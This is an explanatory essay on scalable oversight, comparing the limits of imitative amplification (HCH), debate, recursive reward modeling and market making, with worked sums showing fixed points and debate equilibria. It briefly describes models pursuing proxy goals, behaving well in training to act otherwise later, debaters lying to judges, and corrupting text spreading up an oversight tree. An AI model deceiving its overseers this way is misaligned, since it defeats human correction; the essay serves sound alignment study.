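# What amplification, debate, recursive reward modeling and market making converge to at optimum

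## The four schemes and what it means to ask where they converge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. When nobody can write a goal down as a formula, developers usually have people rate or compare the model's attempts, and training pushes the model toward whatever they rated higher. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *AI safety via debate* that this method can fail when a task is too complicated for a human to judge directly. For example, a teacher who can mark a school essay would mark a forty-thousand-line program by how good it looks, so training would reward looking good. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes the problem to raters' mistaken beliefs about what an AI system did in a complex task, which then affect their feedback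 and the model's training.

Imitative amplification, debate, recursive reward modeling and market making were all proposed between 2018 and 2020 as ways to get a better training signal from the same limited human by having AI systems help. Every real training run stops early, with finite data and an imperfect model, so nobody has seen what any of the four converges to. Researchers still argue about what each scheme would produce if training worked perfectly, and whether anyone should want the result.

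### Who trains on what

Imitative amplification trains a model, M, to copy a human, H, who can consult M. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Training pushes M's answers toward those of Amp(M). As M improves, H gets better help and gives M better answers to copy, and the cycle repeats. H does not have to answer every question, since M can sometimes stand in for H without making much difference. The developers deploy M at the end.

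Debate trains a model to argue against a copy of itself. The two debaters receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. H then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. H only has to choose between two cases for different answers, not produce the answer. Training produces the debater, and a user can take its answer alone or ask to see it defended against an opponent.

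Recursive reward modeling trains a reward model to predict a user's ratings of an agent's attempts at a task, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well on those predictions. The scheme becomes recursive when a task is too hard for the user to rate alone, and agents from earlier rounds, trained on narrower tasks, help with the rating. For example, one might summarize a long document while another checks its sources. The developers deploy the latest agent, which may act in the world as well as answer questions. Because the agent learns from approval instead of copying human answers, the scheme resembles approval-based amplification, a variant of amplification in which H consults M to rate M's answer instead of writing one.

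Market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), trains a model M to predict what a person H will think about a question once the procedure is over. After M's first prediction, a second model, the adversary, produces an argument chosen to move that prediction as far as possible. M predicts again after seeing the argument, and the two models repeat these steps until M's predictions stop changing. M is trained on how close each prediction came to the belief H holds after reading all the arguments, and the adversary on how far each argument moved M's prediction. The name comes from prediction markets, with M setting the price and the adversary trading against it. The developers deploy M and discard the adversary.

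### Minimum, fixed point, equilibrium

People say that each of these schemes "converges" to something, and they use the word for three different mathematical objects.

One sense of convergence is reaching the minimum of a loss. A loss function gives every model a number, which is lower when the model performs better, and ideal training finds a model with the lowest possible number. A simple example is an image classifier trained on a fixed set of labels, which don't change as the classifier improves. Many models may have the same lowest loss, so the loss alone can't be used to choose between them.

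A fixed point is a model that a repeated procedure leaves unchanged. In imitative amplification, the training target Amp(M) depends on M. Each round's minimum is a perfect copy of the current Amp(M), but that copy has a new Amp(M) of its own. The process can stop changing M only where M = Amp(M), meaning that H with M's help gives the same answers as M alone. A fixed point can still be wrong. If H only repeated M's answers, every model would be a fixed point, including one that gave the same answer to every question. H has to contribute something for the equation to determine an answer.

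Hubinger also notes that, because the target moves, a model that took account of its effect on later targets might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human consulting it easier to predict. He therefore wants the model to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its current step and ignores its influence on later steps.

An equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. In debate, no shared score improves as training goes on, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this differs from minimizing a loss function. A player who always trains against the opponent's last habit will cycle from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. The equilibrium is to play each with probability one third, which no opponent can exploit. Similarly, an "optimal" debate strategy is a way of arguing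 that no opponent can beat on average, given the judge.

Imitative amplification involves a minimum within each round and a fixed point across rounds, and debate involves an equilibrium. Recursive reward modeling involves a sequence of optima. At each level, the reward model reaches its lowest prediction error, the agent reaches the highest predicted rating, and the agent then helps the user rate the next agent. If this continues until an agent helps the user rate its own work, the final level is also a fixed point.

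Market making combines these senses of convergence. M minimizes a prediction loss, the adversary maximizes the shift it causes in M's prediction, and the hoped-for result looks like an equilibrium in which no remaining argument would change that prediction. The proposal also uses "converge" for the point within a single question when M's predictions settle, which can happen early in training, with a poor adversary and a wrong prediction. In the later *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models trade evidence with one another, and the price instead converges on a collective belief about the truth, which need not be any one person's final opinion.

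### Outer alignment at optimum

Even if a limit exists and somebody can describe it, we still need a test of whether it is any good. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed one in January 2020. He started from "outer alignment", which means roughly that the loss function agrees with what its designers intend. Read strictly, that could require L = −aU + b, where L is the loss, U measures what we want, and a and b are constants. Hubinger thought such a loss was nearly impossible to find, so he looked for a weaker condition.

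Let X be the set of possible inputs and A the set of possible outputs. Let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from X to A, and let the loss L assign a real number to every model in 𝓜. Write the lowest achievable loss as

ℓ* = min L(M), taken over all M in 𝓜.

Then L is outer aligned at optimum if every M* in 𝓜 with L(M*) = ℓ* is trying to do what we want.

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes Hubinger as requiring that all the models that perform optimally be "aligned with our goals". The condition covers every minimizer because training might land on any of them, so a loss function fails if even one is malign. The word "trying" in his definition leaves room for honest mistakes. Hubinger chose it with imitative amplification in mind, because the limit of that scheme is HCH (for "Humans Consulting HCH"), a tree of humans consulting one another, and humans can mean well and still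 get things wrong. The definition is stated in terms of a loss, so applying it to debate requires replacing "every minimizer" with "every equilibrium strategy". That substitution is harmless if the equilibria are known, but for debate they are disputed.

No training run reaches ℓ*, so it is fair to ask why anyone should care about the models that do. Hubinger's answer goes through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people push on it hard. Exam scores track understanding until schools teach to the exam. A loss function that works tolerably for today's models may come apart from what people want as stronger models push it lower, and a guarantee about the bottom makes this less likely. He runs through four recognized ways in which a measure can fail:

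- *Extremal*: the link between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range and breaks at extreme values.
- *Causal*: measure and goal merely go together, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal.
- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus some noise, and choosing the highest scorer partly means choosing the luckiest.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims games the measure.

Hubinger argues that alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out extremal and causal failures, because the relationship between the training objective and the intended goal is known to hold at the optimum. Regressional and adversarial failures also disappear in the limit, but both can still occur before training reaches it. A model might pursue a stand-in for the objective that scores well, or it might behave well in training in order to do something else afterwards.

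Hubinger presents this as an argument about what is likely. The definition doesn't constrain a model whose loss is slightly above the minimum, as every trained model's is. He adds a more practical reason to work on loss functions, which is that they tend to outlast the architectures trained on them. Researchers still train models to classify images, long after networks with residual connections replaced plain convolutional networks. A good loss function might similarly stay in use for several generations of models.

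### Two objections

In discussion of the definition, one reader argued that no loss function can meet it. Given any model M that reaches the minimum, one can build a model M′ that gives the same output as M on every input, but begins each run by hacking its machine's operating system or by simulating minds that suffer. Any loss that depends only on outputs gives M′ the same score as M, so M′ is also optimal, even though it is plainly not trying to do what we want. The reader allowed one exception, a loss that depends on something besides the output.

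Hubinger replied that when he treats a model as a function, he includes all of its input and output channels. A model that tampers with the operating system has produced a different output, so it is a different function. If a model can hack the system that computes its loss, he considers the loss misspecified.

The reply only partly solves the problem. M′ is no longer identical to M, but the loss still has to penalize the difference, and a loss that compares only typed answers with a human's typed answers would not penalize tampering with the operating system. The suffering simulation is a harder case because it might not leave a trace in any channel. The test is best read as covering behavior in the channels that the loss measures, with other harms left to other safeguards.

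The other objection is that the test is too easy to pass. If the humans in the tree answer only simple arithmetic questions, HCH is trivially aligned and nearly useless. On this view, "HCH is aligned" is uninformative unless someone adds how capable the tree has to be. Hubinger agreed and said instead that HCH built from actual humans with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other systems than to be misaligned. He preferred to speak of HCH for a specific H, since nobody knows what odd things the humans might have to do for the tree to reach a given level of ability. The limit of any of the four schemes can be safe because it can do little, so comparing them requires looking at what each limit can solve as well as what it is trying to do.

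### The optimum and the trained model

Whether the best model under a loss would be good is a separate question from whether training produces a model that aims to minimize that loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do (its purpose) from what the system itself optimizes for (its goal, if it has one). Training selects for behavior on training data, and the objective is part of the training procedure and is never given to the model.

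In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger illustrates the gap with a maze. Developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then try it on larger ones where the arrow is somewhere else. The model may get lost, find the exit, or navigate expertly to the arrow. The last outcome worries him because the model's skill carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal did not. A model that seeks the exit and one that seeks the arrow both get perfect scores in training. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that pursues the intended objective.

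Asking about the optimum assumes that problem away. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) considers models that perform optimally "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", which he explains as having the lowest possible loss on every data point they ever meet. A model that seeks the arrow fails that standard the first time the arrow moves. The claim that imitative amplification leads to HCH relies on the same idealization, since it assumes infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. How close real training comes to these conditions is an empirical question.

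### A sum that H cannot do alone

An arithmetic example makes the limits easier to compare. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time, and the task is to add 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 1, 7 and 4, which total 39. Given 18 and 21, H will say 39, and will catch anyone who claims the sum is 41. Given all eight numbers at once, H can only guess, and if M answers 39 or 41, H has no direct way to tell whether that is right.

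Yet H can do every step of the calculation. Adding neighbors gives 11, 7, 10 and 11; adding those in pairs gives 18 and 21; one more addition gives 39. That is seven sums of two numbers, in three layers. The difficulty is in who arranges the sums and what happens when someone supplies a false partial total. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* used a list of this kind to compare market making with debate, allowing each argument to mention only two numbers. The example suits all four schemes because the sum has one right answer and breaks cleanly into smaller sums. Nobody has shown that a question such as whether a new drug trial is ethical breaks up the same way.

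Proposals for where training should lead differ over whose assisted judgment to trust. Hubinger has argued for the tree of humans because people can at least describe it and reason about its parts, whereas nobody knows what perfect debate looks like. Irving and colleagues favor debate because a judge may be able to settle questions far beyond their own ability by picking the better of two arguments. Proponents of recursive reward modeling point to the assisted user, whose ratings can also cover long tasks and actions that no human could demonstrate. Market making aims at the belief H would hold after hearing every relevant argument, which Hubinger thinks is closer to considered human opinion than the result of a contest between the two most convincing positions. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), thinks the optimum is the wrong thing to study, because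 a loss function shapes a network's cognition step by step, as a chisel shapes a statue, and does not have to resemble the result.

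## Imitative amplification and the tree of humans

Of the four schemes, imitative amplification has the limit that is easiest to write down. That limit is HCH, the tree of humans, which can be derived in a few lines, though whether anyone should trust such a tree requires a longer argument.

### From Amp(M) to HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how H uses M's help in Amp(M). H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion, which M answers. H reads that answer and writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of subquestions, H answers Q. H has no outside score for judging the answer, so the standard lies in how H picks the subquestions and combines the replies, which takes value judgments as well as facts.

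M then learns to give H's final answer as soon as it sees Q, without the steps in between. Let D be the set of training questions, and let d measure how far apart two answers are, with d = 0 when they are the same. The imitation loss is

L(M) = the average, over all Q in D, of d(M(Q), Amp(M)(Q)).

Each training step holds the target Amp(M)(Q) fixed, so M can improve its score only by changing its own answer. If H doesn't always answer a question the same way, d compares two probability distributions over answers instead of two answers, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

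The loss cannot go below zero, and a model reaches zero only if M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q) for every Q in D. But H may also ask M things that D leaves out, and then nothing in the loss keeps M's replies sensible. Christiano and colleagues therefore want D to cover every subquestion that comes up along the way, and they make this the designer's job. If D contains every possible question, and nothing limits the size of the model or the length of training, the model to aim for satisfies

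M = Amp(M)

on all inputs. (A model too small to hold what Amp(M) knows is another matter, since the nearest it can get to a very good answer may be a bad one.)

This equation unrolls. Amp(M) is H consulting M. But M gives the same answers as Amp(M), so H might as well be consulting another copy of H who consults M, and so on down:

M = Amp(M) = Amp(Amp(M)) = Amp(Amp(Amp(M))) = …

After n substitutions there are n levels of humans with M underneath. If every line of questioning ends after finitely many steps, then for large enough n no question reaches M, and the answer comes entirely from the humans.

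Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, had already described this object in January 2016. In the version he reposted on LessWrong, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano credits the recursive acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. HCH was the best way he knew to say precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" might mean. The copy on Arbital, *Humans consulting HCH*, describes it as "a pretty problematic model" but one with few rivals.

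Because nobody can build an infinite tree, Christiano also defined versions that could be built. For a prediction algorithm P, he writes HCHᴾ for P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P's prediction of what HCH itself would say would generally be more accurate, but a developer can collect examples only for HCHᴾ, because a real person can consult P but not the infinite tree. HCHᴾ also can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected that it would be less capable.

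### The sum as a tree

To add the earlier list 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 1, 7, 4, the person at the top, who can't add eight numbers but can cut the list in half, asks one copy of H for the sum of 3, 8, 5, 2 and another for the sum of 9, 1, 7, 4. Those two people halve their lists and ask two more people each. The four people at the bottom each add one pair without help. Everyone above them adds the two sums they get back, and the person at the top answers 39. The tree has seven people, one for each addition.

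Training builds the same tree from the bottom up. An untrained M answers at random, so it can't help H, but H can add pairs alone. After one round, M can add pairs too. In the next round, H asks M for two pair sums and gets good replies, so M learns to add lists of four. After another round, M can add lists of eight.

A reader of the 2016 post asked how the recursion stops, since a Hugh who passes every question to the machine contributes nothing at any level. Another reader replied that some strategies do fail this way, but Hugh can avoid it by answering whatever he can and splitting up only what is too complicated, as the people in the addition tree do. The first reader objected that the machine would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached himself, but faster. That is true for the eight numbers, since a patient person with a pencil also gets 39, but the tree is useful when the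 work would take one person longer than a lifetime.

### Budgets and pointers

Any tree that people actually run has to be finite. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the nonprofit Ought, gives each question a budget, which is the total number of calls to a human that may go into answering it. When H asks a subquestion, H also decides how much of the remaining budget to give it, and the reply includes the amount used. HCH is the case with an unlimited budget. A budget of seven is enough for the addition tree, since the person at the top uses one call and gives three to each half.

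Budgets do not help with a question that is too long to read. If the list had a million numbers, the person at the top could not read it. Ought's solution is a pointer, a short tag that stands for a text of any length. H can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. The top person would then receive "the sum of #1", ask someone for pointers to the two halves of #1, and ask two others for the sums of those halves, without reading any number in the list.

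In weak HCH, messages are ordinary text of limited length. In strong HCH, messages may contain pointers, and H can also keep a pointer to someone consulted earlier and send that person a follow-up question. Many people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, but Christiano came to use it for the strong one, so people sometimes misunderstand each other.

According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), the weak tree can in principle solve any problem a computer can solve in exponential time, while the strong tree can solve any problem a computer can solve at all.

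It is much less clear what a finite tree of real people could do. A LessWrong reader asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Including the person at the top, that comes to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years, though no one works for more than a day. Christiano guessed that such a tree, with pointers, could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

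### When there is only one answer

The equation M = Amp(M) can have one solution, several or none. It has exactly one if H always breaks questions into smaller ones.

To see why, give every question a whole-number size, such as the length of the list for the sums, and suppose that H only asks subquestions smaller than the question at hand. Let M and N be two models that both satisfy the equation. On questions of the smallest size, H has no smaller question to ask and answers alone, so M and N both give H's own answer. Now suppose M and N agree on every question smaller than some size s, and take a question of size s. H's first subquestion is the same whichever model is helping, because H has read the same thing in both cases. That subquestion is smaller than s, so M and N give the same reply. The same reasoning applies to each later subquestion, so the final answer is the same too. M and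 N therefore agree at size s and, by induction, on every question.

The proof shows that the answer is unique, not that it is correct. If H always took 7 + 4 to be 12, the fixed point would still be unique, but it would give 40 for the list above.

The argument fails if the questions don't get smaller, as a commenter on *AI safety via market making* showed with a small example. Someone asks H for 100 + 100. H decides that this is the same as 2 × 100 and asks for that. The next person decides that 2 × 100 is the same as 100 + 100 and asks for that. Both steps are correct arithmetic, but the equation now requires only that M give the same answer to both questions, so both 200 and 150 satisfy it. In the commenter's version, the first person has a budget of three, the second two and the third one. The third person has no budget left for help and guesses 150, which the other two pass back up.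 A larger budget only makes the chain longer, and the last person still has to guess.

Training doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the untrained M answers 150 to "100 + 100" and 170 to "2 × 100". If M copies Amp(M) perfectly in each round, the two answers keep swapping and never settle. If H instead asked M the same question H was given and then said the opposite, no definite answer could satisfy the equation.

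Another commenter on Christiano's post suggested that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. A model that always gave that answer would be a valid fixed point. Christiano agreed that when the questions don't bottom out, HCH isn't uniquely defined even for a given H. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the good one by magic. Requiring the questions to shrink at each level rules out this case, because the people at the bottom consult nobody and so never read the text.

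In the discussion of market making, Hubinger similarly conceded that if H doesn't break problems into smaller ones, HCH can have several fixed points, and whatever selects among them could have a lot of power over the result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that people who carefully avoid loops and endless deferrals would leave only one fixed point in theory, but training reaches only a finite depth and people may not always reduce problems to strictly smaller ones. The choice of fixed point would then depend on how the early models happened to make their predictions. If those models favored answers that made the world easier to predict, the result could be highly unsafe. A model asked to predict H consulting M is also partly predicting itself, which allows self-fulfilling prophecies.

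How much of a problem this is depends on whether H can avoid loops in practice. Hubinger thinks H could in principle do so for any computable claim. The commenter replied that this was like saying H could in principle write down a perfect reward function. Still, the commenter thought loops might not matter much, because there are usually many ways to reach a true answer and they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. A simple remedy is to attach to each subquestion the chain of questions that led to it. The third person would then see that "100 + 100" had already come up and could reply that the question is circular. This works only if each person can read a longer message, and how much each person should read is disputed.

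### The case for trusting the tree

Hubinger's case for HCH is that it consists entirely of humans, whose behavior the developers can control by choosing H, training H and giving H written instructions. The optimization power, meaning whatever steers the answers toward some outcomes over others, should then all come from people who are trying to help. Hubinger contrasts this with memetic selection, in which an idea spreads because it gets people to repeat it. The most important instruction is that H must not carry out arbitrary programs step by step. A person who mechanically follows a program adds no judgment, and a tree of such people could run an optimizer that none of them understands.

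This argument is stronger than an appeal to human goodness because nobody has to know in advance what a superhuman answer looks like. Developers only need to ask whether this person, with these instructions, would do something terrible with this question and these replies, and they can test that on real people. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) defends iterated amplification on related grounds. Because M learns from the amplified human from the beginning, alignment is part of how a strong system develops, which lowers the chance of accidents or misuse. The paper explicitly makes this conditional on humans being able to break complex tasks down safely.

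Two qualifications apply even if the tree is good. First, the argument is about the tree, and M only has to match the tree's answers. Christiano and colleagues expect training to discard the decomposition, so M may get its answers in a completely different way. Second, the tree gives whatever reply H would choose to give, which may not answer the question. If H would refuse to explain how to make a poison, or would tell a user a comforting lie, the tree would do the same.

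### What careful people can do together

Critics point out that societies also consist of humans, and societies often do things that no sensible member would have chosen. Ought describes how this could happen in the tree. Each person sees only part of the whole and does their best with it, without doing anything that looks like a mistake from their position.

Suppose someone asks whether a drug is safe. A person near the bottom of the tree reports that no patient died in a trial of forty people. The person above, who wants one line, writes that there were no deaths in the trial. The next person up writes that the trial found no safety problems, and the person at the top answers that the drug is safe. Each of them shortened a true report in a reasonable way, but the first to do so left out the size of the trial, which should have decided the answer.

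Ordinary mistakes also add up. If each person in the addition tree makes a mistake one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake among the seven is nearly 7 percent, and for a list of a million numbers a mistake is almost certain. Ought concludes that reliability has to grow along with capability. It suggests letting people go back and improve earlier work, with any change flagged for whoever relied on it. It also suggests a command that turns the whole tree into something H can inspect, so that H can assign others to look for faults. But Ought sees a bootstrapping problem, because finding a fault in an enormous tree by looking at one small piece at a time is itself hard, and the tree might need the ability it lacks in order to acquire it.

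Defenders reply that HCH doesn't have to be efficient. Unlike a company, it can spend 99 percent of its time checking its own work. It can run many teams in parallel, have them criticize one another, and accept that most will fail, as in science. On this view, the comparison with bureaucracies shows that HCH may waste a lot of effort, not that it would be misaligned.

That works well against random errors. It works less well against shared errors, because everybody in the tree is H. If H thinks 7 + 4 is 12, nine copies of H will all agree on 12. Repeating the sum can't expose the mistake, but a different split can. 1 + 7 is 8, 8 + 4 is 12, and 9 more makes 21, so the total is 39 again. H has to know another route to the answer and notice that the two results disagree. On moral and political questions, H's mistakes may be the same along every route, so H may never notice a disagreement. Google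 DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), raises this point about all schemes that reduce hard questions to easier ones, since people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which still lists iterated amplification among the proposed forms of oversight, cites two 2026 studies of how people use a model's help. Jain and colleagues found that people avoided relying too much on a model when they saw its evidence without its verdict, but not when they saw the verdict. Xu and colleagues found that showing people a model's answers led them to rely on it for exactly the low-confidence items where human input was most needed. Neither study tested HCH. But members of a tree who exchange short answers see mostly verdicts, so a developer who takes these results seriously would instruct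 H to ask for reasons too, which would require longer messages.

### How much each person should read

Longer messages make the tree less clumsy but easier to attack. Someone in a very large tree may read a text that corrupts them, such as a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or an odd string of words that happens to trigger a harmful reaction. The text might be in the original question or turn up by chance. That person can then put something similar in their reply, which can corrupt the person above them, and so on up to the top of the tree. Shrinking the questions at each level doesn't prevent this, because the harmful text comes from outside and doesn't need a loop to sustain it.

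Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of human overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer reads enough text at a time to follow an argument, perhaps a page or more, while a low-bandwidth overseer reads only a few words. A thousand-word vocabulary allows a million possible two-word messages, and a team could check H's reaction to each in advance. For messages of three hundred words, there are 10^900 possibilities, too many to check.

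Someone who sees two words at a time can't exercise much judgment. They can look up the pair in a manual and follow its instructions. A large enough tree of such people can still compute a great deal, but only by carrying out a program, and Hubinger's case for trusting HCH depends on their not doing that. Hubinger thinks the scheme needs high-bandwidth overseers and doubts that low-bandwidth ones can do very much. In his view, the ban on arbitrary programs limits what HCH can do but doesn't threaten its alignment. Critics answer that writing a ban that leaves the system highly capable could itself take a lot of alignment work.

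Ought describes an intermediate approach called meta-execution. H receives a pointer to a suspicious question instead of reading it, and decides how other people should process it. One of them may learn only that #1 is "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and another may open a single word. Text that would corrupt H if read whole may not do so in fragments, since a person who reads a letter one word at a time won't be moved by a threat in it. That person won't notice sarcasm either, however, so some of the meaning may be lost. Each step that H would have taken alone also requires its own tree.

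Skills that people can't put into words are hard for the tree. A translator often knows that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to say why, and so can't pass that knowledge on as a subquestion. Hubinger mentions flashes of insight as another possible gap. He thinks imitative amplification can compete with other methods as long as the people who supply the training data, who may be specially trained, can always break a hard task into easier ones. If they can't, H may have to search through candidate answers for one that people approve of, which brings back the risks of optimizing for approval.

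In a critique published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's answer to each difficulty seemed to make some other difficulty worse. He saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". Bandwidth is an example. Letting H read more exposes H to attack, letting H read less reduces H to clerical work, and forbidding clerical work may leave a tree that can't do much. Defenders need one setting that is acceptable on all three counts, and nobody has yet shown one.

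Christiano had acknowledged the tension in the 2016 post. He wrote that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests, and he left open whether a prudent person could achieve both. The 2018 experiments could not settle the question because a hand-coded program took H's place in all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world problems.

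## Debate and the honest equilibrium

In a tree of humans, someone has to know how to split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, the two models do that work, and H only has to say which of them did better. Game theory guarantees that such a contest has an optimal strategy, but not that this strategy is honest, and most of the dispute about debate is over whether it is.

### The game and its value

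In the notation of Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate a question q. They give answers a₀ and a₁, possibly the same, and then make a fixed number of statements s₀, s₁ and so on. The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Write J(q, a, s) for the probability that the judge picks Alice after reading answers a and statements s. Because the texts have limited length, there are only finitely many possible debates, so in principle one can solve the game backwards. Suppose Bob speaks last. For every exchange that could lead up to his last statement, he picks the one that makes J smallest. Alice, speaking just before him, can work out what he will pick, so she chooses the statement that leaves J largest after his reply. Carrying this back to the opening gives

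V = max over a₀, min over a₁, max over s₀, min over s₁, … of J(q, a, s).

V is the value of the game. Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least V whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that keeps her probability of winning at or below V whatever she does. Chess has a value for the same reason, though nobody has computed it. If the debaters speak at the same time, solving backwards takes more work, but von Neumann's minimax theorem still guarantees a value as long as they can choose their statements at random.

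If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and pairing strategies from different equilibria also gives that value. Debate therefore avoids one problem of imitative amplification, whose several fixed points can give very different answers, with only the training history determining which one is reached.

The value also determines which answer Alice defends. An optimal Alice opens with the answer that gives her the highest chance of winning if both debaters play perfectly from then on. Irving and colleagues use the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Alaska was a bad opening, and with more training she will open with something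 else. She can't switch to Hawaii during the debate, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to Go, where each move amounts to an argument that "my strategy is the better one".

### Honesty as an extra assumption

The definition of W does not refer to truth, so the mathematics of the game applies even when the judge is unwise. If the judge always believes whichever debater names the larger number, the game still has a value and an equilibrium. When the question is the sum of eight small numbers, the best opening is then the largest number that fits in the answer box.

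The incentive to be honest therefore has to come from the judge. Irving and colleagues' central claim is the extra assumption that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed recursive reward modeling, also treats debate as depending on this assumption. It raises the questions of whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

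A more exact condition comes from Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on work that a team at OpenAI did in late 2019. They require that, against every dishonest strategy, the judge prefers honesty more than half the time. A short argument shows why that is enough. Suppose that the rules treat both debaters alike, for instance because they speak simultaneously. Then neither has an advantage, the value is 1/2, and no strategy can beat an equilibrium strategy more than half the time. Treat honesty as a single strategy h, and suppose that some equilibrium strategy lies with probability p. Against it, h wins with probability

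(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × w,

where w is the rate at which h beats those lies. The condition makes w greater than 1/2. If p were above zero, h would win more than half the time, which is impossible against an equilibrium strategy. So p is zero, and every equilibrium is honest.

The judge can be quite naive under this argument. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and to accept as true anything both debaters agree on. This is terrible advice when both are lying, but it does no harm at equilibrium, because either liar could win more often by turning honest. They say they had not worked out how the assumption might affect training, when both models may well be lying.

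The condition must hold for every dishonest strategy, so a single lie that H believes despite any rebuttal would break it. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge is attached to, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggest majority votes among several judges, training, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. The conclusion applies only to questions for which some combination of judge and instructions meets the condition.

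### A lie about a sum

The central claim clearly holds for the sum from earlier. The numbers 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 1, 7 and 4 add up to 39, and H can add only two numbers at a time. Alice lies and says the total is 45.

1. Asked to support her total, Alice says that the first four numbers add up to 18 and the last four to 27. H can check that 18 + 27 = 45, so the split is consistent.
2. Bob disputes 27. (The last four numbers add up to 21.)
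3. Alice says that 27 = 10 + 17, with 10 for the pair 9 and 1, and 17 for the pair 7 and 4.
4. Bob disputes 17.
5. H adds 7 and 4, gets 11, and declares Bob the winner.

Alice could only have moved the error, because two correct partial totals would add up to 39, not the 45 she claimed. Whenever she splits a false total, at least one part is false, so Bob can keep disputing a false part until it is the sum of two numbers that H can see. If Alice had honestly answered 39, every split she offered would have been correct, and whatever Bob disputed, H would eventually have added a pair of numbers and found that she was right.

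H did three additions here instead of the seven needed for the whole sum. The difference grows with the length of the list. Summing a million numbers takes nearly a million additions, but halving the list twenty times is enough to reach a single pair.

### The case for this limit

The best argument for debate generalizes the sum example. The opponent chooses which point to attack, so a liar has to defend a false claim where it is weakest. In competitive debating between people, a speaker loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered. But under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, and H should then rule against her even if her other points were more moving. They admit that judges may find this unnatural and will need explicit instructions.

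The judge also only has to follow one line of argument. The full reason for an answer is the tree of every point, counterpoint and reply, which is too big to read. If both debaters are strong, each will steer toward the branch that helps it most, so the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game of Go learns something about who is better, even if the amateur can't evaluate the moves.

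H may not even need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, and H, without knowing what the words mean, checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Alice can't switch to a different lemma when she loses, because she committed to identifying the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they left open whether real people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't know.

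Two further rules protect honest debaters. One lets them win by admitting ignorance, provided they successfully argue that the question can't be settled within the debate. Without that condition, "nobody can know" would be a safe answer to every question. The other, cross-examination, deals with vague language. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The honest answer is eight, and the liar says nine. When challenged, the liar says that five of them are no greater than 10, and then that two of those five lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one.

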